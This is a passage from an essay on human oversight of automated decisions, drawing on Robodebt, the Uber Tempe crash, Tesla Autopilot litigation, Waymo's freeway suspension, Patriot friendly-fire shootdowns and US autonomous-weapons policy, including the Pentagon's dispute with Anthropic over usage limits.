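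In a sealed chapter, the inquiry named some people for possible further action. It sent the relevant parts to the heads of several agencies, the public service commissioner, the anti-corruption commissioner, the federal police and the president of the law society in Canberra. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* describes the taskforce that the commission then set up to examine officials' conduct. Disciplining people who had already left was particularly difficult. The inquiry recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow formal disciplinary declarations against them and other former employees.

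### The law that Australia has not yet passed

The EU restricts automated decisions through Article 22 of the GDPR, but Australia still has no general law on their use by government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider one. It also recommended that people have a clear way to seek review, that they get a plain explanation of how each system works, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It suggested a body with the power to audit automated systems.

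Independent experts would probably have quickly spotted the problem with averaging if the department had published its rules in 2015. A right to review would have helped less on its own, because recipients already had one and the department ignored the implications of the tribunal's decisions for other recipients. An auditor could help by examining all the debts together, but it would need the power to halt a system as well as criticise it.

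In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. On automated decisions, it committed only to considering a law and an auditing body (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

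Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would cover decisions about aged care, disability support and unemployment payments. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation, give people a right to review, and let officials override a computer's decision. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

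A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by Australia's privacy law will have to include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). A similar notice in 2016 might have told welfare recipients that software was assessing their income, but it would not have stopped the software from raising a debt when they failed to reply.

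## Automated driving and the handover to a person

In a partly automated car, a driver who doesn't respond can cause a death within seconds, whereas Robodebt took weeks or months to turn a failure to respond into a debt. Steering and braking are binding actions because they affect people's safety immediately and can't be undone. Doing nothing is rarely a safe default, because the car keeps moving if nobody slows it down.

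### Supervising a car and taking over from one

Engineers usually describe automated cars with a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway. The driver may watch a film but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the car does not depend on a person to take over, although a Level 4 car works only in certain places or conditions.

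A Level 2 driver is on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense and can override the car at any time. A Level 3 driver is out of the loop until the car signals a handover, and must then do all the driving.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes the steps of such a handover. When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration, and may also start to slow down. The driver puts the film aside, looks at the road, works out what is happening and begins to steer or brake. The takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action, and the time budget runs from the alert to the point where the automation reaches its limit.

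At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres per second. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, or about 76 metres at that speed. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, or about 19 to 550 metres.

These times show only how quickly drivers start to take control. Researchers typically stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either before understanding why a takeover is needed.

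Average times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, about 7% of them would have needed more than seven seconds, a time budget that many studies use. However, these drivers were in no immediate danger, and people tend to take longer when they have more time, so fewer might exceed seven seconds in an emergency.

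Liang and colleagues calculate from ten studies that the recommended time budget exceeded the takeover time by six seconds on average. With an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, the car would have to request a takeover 8.65 seconds before reaching the problem, which is 240 metres at 100 km/h. Its sensors may not reach that far. The Uber test car that crashed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had radar with a range of up to 180 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in 6.5 seconds. A long warning is therefore practical when the car approaches the end of a mapped motorway, but much less so when it comes upon an overturned lorry.

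Drivers who are warned very early may see no danger, treat the request to take over as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues favour a time budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic.

In Level 2 cars, drivers often take over without a request from the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers start many interventions themselves, so researchers cannot time them from an alert. Experiments with alerts are a poor guide to these cases because the driver must first notice that the car has missed something.

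### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee in the driving seat, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

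The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The NTSB reconstructed how the software then classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
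| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |

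The changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane, whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people who crossed that way.

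Uber built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. For that second, or until the operator took control, the software suppressed emergency braking while it checked the danger and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

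When the delay began, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact, and it travelled about 19 metres during the delay. At the braking rate that police measured on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop. If it had started braking when the delay began, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, it would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph. But removing the delay alone would have slowed the car much less, because Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly its software could brake.

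The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency brakes, but Uber's design turned them off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

That left Vasquez to prevent the collision. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final long glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

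The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. That time is close to the average takeover time in experiments, but an attentive operator would already have been looking at the road.

### The operator and the company

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not explain why in her letter. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat should have seen.

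Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, as The Independent reported, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Scripps News reported that the plea agreement could reduce the offence to a misdemeanour.

The driver's lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind wheel fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. If so, her work distracted her, and Uber would deserve more of the blame. But the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, and she had told investigators that her work phone was on the passenger seat. She had also said that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but it recorded no input from her at that time.

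Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits Vasquez, because she had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road. Uber's rules banned phone use, and she had completed this route 73 times with the automation on. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread confusing instruments, Vasquez was not watching the road, and it was fair to blame her for that.

It was less fair to punish only her. An ordinary operator would probably have seen Herzberg, but over tens of thousands of trips, some operator was likely to be looking away when the software failed. Research consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber nevertheless relied on one person's attention after removing other protections. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It rarely reviewed video from the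 cameras facing operators, even though its occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. It also had no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A criminal case against Uber would have been much harder to prove than that a driver looked away, because prosecutors would have had to show that several separate engineering and staffing decisions together amounted to one offence.

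### How a Florida jury divided the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility by percentage, as a jury in Miami did in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that he had to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

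At that speed, the car travelled another 28 metres for each second McGee spent looking for the phone. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. As in Tempe, the car's sensors detected the danger, but the car did not stop.

Tesla blamed McGee, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant for its own conduct and deter others. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, more than four fifths of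 it in punitive damages, although it bore only a third of the fault.

In February 2026, the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek reported that she had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for conduct in the case that she called "willful" and "deliberate".

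Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, which represents American businesses, and other trade groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. They argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise, also asked the court to reverse the judgment. The court could reduce the punitive damages without changing the division of fault.

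Tesla has since settled similar cases before they reached a jury. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) describes a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim go ahead that Tesla had misrepresented the system.

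That claim concerns what drivers believe about their role, and a driver who thinks the car doesn't need supervision will be more willing to search for a phone. A manufacturer that encourages this belief weakens the supervision its system depends on, so it seems right for the manufacturer to share the cost when supervision fails. McGee still knew he had taken his eyes off the road, and the jury reflected that by assigning him the larger share of responsibility.

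### Britain's rule for the moment of handover

In both American cases, courts and prosecutors had to decide after a death who was responsible for the driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to settle this in advance. It covers vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to travel safely without anyone monitoring them. A person supervising a Level 2 system remains an ordinary driver, so the Act would have protected neither Vasquez nor McGee.

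Suppose a woman switches on an authorised self-driving feature on a motorway. She legally stops being the driver and becomes the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or changes lanes dangerously, she has not committed a driving offence. She still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the authorised self-driving entity, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must ensure the car continues to meet the conditions of its authorisation. The government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information can be a crime. Cars without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, also need a licensed operator.

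The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The woman keeps her immunity until she takes control or the time allowed for the handover runs out, and then she is responsible for the driving again. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond, for example by stopping. Vasquez had no such period, because the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The length of the period matters a great deal. With a five-second demand at 100 km/h, the woman would become responsible after 139 metres, perhaps just as she was beginning to understand the traffic around her. The statute could then make her a moral crumple zone. Ten seconds would exceed the 8.65 seconds derived from Liang and colleagues' figures, but some drivers would still need longer. The government has asked for views on a minimum period, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated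 vehicles*. A minimum would protect users best if companies also had to give more warning whenever the car can predict that it will reach its limit.

The scheme is not yet running, so nobody can claim the immunity. The Act became law on 20 May 2024. In December 2025 the Department for Transport published a call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, which covers authorisation, transition demands and penalties. In June 2026 the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles*, on the safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, describes ten draft principles and a core aim that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. CMS expects the government to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

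### Brakes that act because the driver has not

A Level 3 car prompts a person to take over when its automation cannot cope. Automatic emergency braking reverses this handover by acting when the person has failed to. The Volvo system that Uber turned off warns the driver of an imminent collision, then applies the brakes without waiting for approval if the driver neither brakes nor steers away.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In the simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations, because it slowed enough to give her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

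Volvo had an interest in this result, and it assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed track with a moving dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. A fairly simple automatic brake would probably have protected Herzberg better than a more advanced driving system and a distracted supervisor did.

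The trigger for emergency braking is partly a technical limit and partly an automated decision. A fixed rule can handle distance and closing speed, but the system must also recognise a pedestrian. It can therefore fail to brake when it should or brake when it should not, and a needless emergency stop can cause the car behind to crash. Of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars before the Tempe crash, 25 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused them, but the number helps to explain why Uber worried about false alarms.

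After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed its software to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency brakes switched on. It reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show how the changes would have worked at 44 mph, the car's speed in the crash.

Emergency braking also leaves responsibility clearer than a handover does. The driver is driving until the system steps in, and remains responsible for failing to see a pedestrian the system also misses. If the system brakes for no reason, the driver did nothing to cause it, so the manufacturer is the obvious one to explain it.

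### Who can stop a driverless fleet

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to take over. If its software handles a situation badly, every other car running it may do the same, so someone needs the power to stop them all.

In California that power belongs to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 it changed the permit of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to bar its cars from the state's freeways. The DMV had found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

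The patrol car incident shows why automated cars need a different kind of control. Police can slow traffic by driving in front of it because human drivers recognise the manoeuvre and stay behind. The officer had no comparable way to control a car that did not respond like a human driver, or to prevent the next one from doing the same, but the DMV could prevent it by changing one permit.

Waymo's freeway suspension worked like an organisational circuit breaker, since it stopped safe journeys along with dangerous ones. But Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes that the cars could still use ordinary streets, where they travel more slowly.

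Waymo then stopped its freeway service everywhere. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), it had offered the service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV's order applied only to the first two areas, so Waymo itself decided to stop in the other three.

Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its locations the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car, and the NTSB recommended that the state require such applications. An application lets a regulator ask how a company will prevent crashes before one happens, and a permit gives the regulator something to restrict when the first warnings appear, as California did with Waymo. But a state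 regulator cannot restrict cars in another state, so the California DMV's order does not prevent Waymo from returning to the freeways of Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

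## Air-defence missiles and autonomous weapons

In air defence, the binding action is the launch of an interceptor missile. A driverless taxi can usually stop when its software is unsure what lies ahead, but an air-defence crew has little time to decide because a missile may be heading towards it. If the crew fires at the wrong object, it may kill friendly pilots, and if it holds fire, the people it is protecting may die. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side.

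### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery's radar scans the sky and tracks each object it detects. A computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, using features such as its flight path. According to MIT Technology Review, the computer can also predict where a missile will land, and operators see its conclusions as icons on a screen. The predicted landing point helps set priorities, since a missile heading for a barracks matters more than one heading for empty desert.

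The battery also sends out a coded signal, and equipment on friendly aircraft should reply automatically. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF). If the battery then fires, the interceptor steers itself towards the target.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two ways of reaching that last step. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These are Baum and Laux's gate and switch. If the crew does nothing, the battery fires only in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight.

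Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first deployed it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to handle each step. Patriot's apparent success persuaded the Army that it could rely on automatic fire.

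### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The computer's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use worldwide and were broad enough that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

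An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado sent none, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could check only for an encrypted reply, because nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The computer treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, much as Robodebt treated a lack of reply as grounds for a debt.

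The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it had to reach headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked a wider picture of nearby aircraft.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different stages of the decision. Even a minute would have left little time to ask another unit over a relayed radio link.

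The Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the inquiry's words. If this crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

According to the inquiry, the crew launched the interceptor and followed the rules for self-defence. The trigger was therefore human, at least in form. But like the Cigna doctors, the crew had little information beyond the software's classification.

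### An order that turned out to mean "fire"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no interceptor could be fired until somebody made a launcher ready.

According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference in early April produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant the batteries to prepare and wait, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit. Its own radar picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and it destroyed the jet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley's earlier report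 gives a simpler version, in which the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile.

The commanders required a human decision before the automatic firing step but left that step unchanged. The tactical director could hold fire, but lost that power by issuing an order that sounded like a precaution. Requiring a separate command to fire, even once the launchers were ready, would have provided the second look that the commanders wanted.

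### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

Two of the 11 targets that US batteries engaged (18%) were friendly. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, so a crew could watch the system for weeks without seeing it go wrong. The crews had good reason to trust the system's picture of the sky in general, but much less reason to trust it when it reported an attack. Face searches of large databases have the same problem.

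Crews were also poorly prepared to notice the exception. An American general described their work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for relying on rote drills.

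### What changed, and who was held responsible

After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each launch. This organisational rule protected aircraft, but approval was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more interceptors in that campaign, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

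The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and fixing the encrypted IFF system, which had also performed badly in training exercises. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for every aircraft's IFF to be checked after take-off and for a cockpit warning whenever it failed. The US Army increased oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

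These changes did not remove the problem. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley and his colleagues found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He reported similar incidents in later tests, especially when crews met situations they had not rehearsed. Friendly fire has also occurred with other systems, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many factors, some of them systemic.

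Nobody was punished for the 2003 shootings. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

The F/A-18 case came closer to punishment, because an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

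Sparing the tactical director a reprimand seems right, because it would have made the director a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an arrangement in which "ready" had the same effect as "fire". But the Army knew about the classification errors and still trained its crews to trust the system, and the published findings do not hold any senior officer or designer personally responsible for that. The Robodebt inquiry, by contrast, named the ministers and officials it blamed.

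### Petrov's doubt

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* retells the best-known example of a person overruling a warning system. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Oko soon showed five missiles. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

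Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a second kind of sensor to consult, some knowledge of how an attack would look, and minutes to think. He also could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and one of them might have shared his doubts.

Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a convincing false alarm by using knowledge that the machine does not have. It is very little evidence of how often people would do so, because it is a single case. Even if officers in his position recognised only one false alarm in 20, there would be a 5% chance of seeing a success in a single case. It also does not show how Petrov would have judged a real attack, since an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night.

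In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter. The captain gave the order to fire, killing all 290 people on the airliner. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines Flight 655 and two other airliners alongside the Patriot shootings.

### The case for automatic fire

Suppose 20 missiles will arrive within the next minute and an operator needs ten seconds to assess each one. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can authorise fire against only six, and the other 14 get through however good the operator's judgement is. In automatic mode, the battery can engage as many as its radar and interceptor supply allow, while the operator uses the minute to look for any track that seems wrong.

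Even Hawley, who had warned against relying on automatic mode since 1992, accepts that an attack by large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high degree of automation. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles in 2003, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. The deaths of three airmen have to be weighed against the number of people those missiles might otherwise have killed, which nobody can know.

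This argument supports automatic fire against missiles more than against aircraft, which are slower and may be friendly. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it. A battery could fire automatically only at tracks that behave like ballistic missiles and wait for approval before firing at anything else. This rule would probably have saved the Tornado if the battery's crew had also had better information. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the batteries were already limited to engaging ballistic missiles and the false track looked like one.

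### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy allows for this kind of automation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons sets out how the department may acquire weapons that fire without human approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and rank potential targets and steer itself towards the selected ones.

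A commander can therefore exercise judgement in advance by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on and what it may be used against. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The bank committee similarly controlled future refusals by choosing 580 as its cut-off.

The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The last requirement addresses the kind of failure seen in the F/A-18 shooting, in which an officer did not know, or did not remember, what the system would do next.

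The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, but it exempts several groups of weapons. One group is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against very fast or very large attacks. These weapons may fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

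How much these rules achieve depends on how the military applies them. In 2017, Hawley found that a similar requirement for "positive human control" of air-defence systems had had little effect in about 20 years, and that officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September, and there were no public reports of a new version by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

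### Can a supplier say no?

The same memorandum deals with a dispute over whether an AI company can restrict how the military uses its models. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the US. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as coercive and unprecedented. The government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

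The dispute was over who could rule out a whole class of uses in advance, not whether a company should approve individual shots. Anthropic wanted to set such a limit, much as a deny rule in its coding agent blocks a class of commands, and the Pentagon wanted to keep that choice for itself. This matters because Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that fire without a person's approval, so a promise to use a model lawfully does not guarantee that a person will approve each shot.

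The June memorandum took the Pentagon's side. A company can no longer withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns. Nguyen and Horowitz add in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and that the military chain of command is accountable for how it uses AI.

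Soldiers may be depending on a model in the middle of an operation, which is a good reason to stop its supplier from withdrawing it then. The chain of command is also easier to hold accountable if nobody outside it can interfere. But these reasons are weaker against a limit that both sides agree before the military starts using the model, because commanders can then take it into account in their plans. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail. And because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, a contract would protect against a change of policy.

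Even an agreed limit would need a clearer definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that people routinely mix up the terms for different kinds of weapon. A Patriot battery in automatic mode chooses its targets and fires without approval, but a person can stop it. Lawyers could disagree about whether that makes it fully autonomous.

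International negotiators face the same difficulty. States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Many governments want binding rules, which the US and Russia have long resisted.

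### Whom could anyone blame for a machine's war crime?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to use fully autonomous weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what these weapons did, which is a military version of Matthias's responsibility gap. Suppose such a weapon chooses to bomb surrendering soldiers. Its designers may have warned that it would sometimes act unpredictably. The commander who sent it out did not order the bombing and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

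The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to release the weapon, just as an officer who fires inaccurate artillery near a village is responsible for the risk, even without knowing where each shell will land. Sparrow answers that this comparison becomes less fair as more of the choice passes to the machine. But the less an officer knows about what a weapon will do, the more reckless it is to release it near people who may be surrendering.

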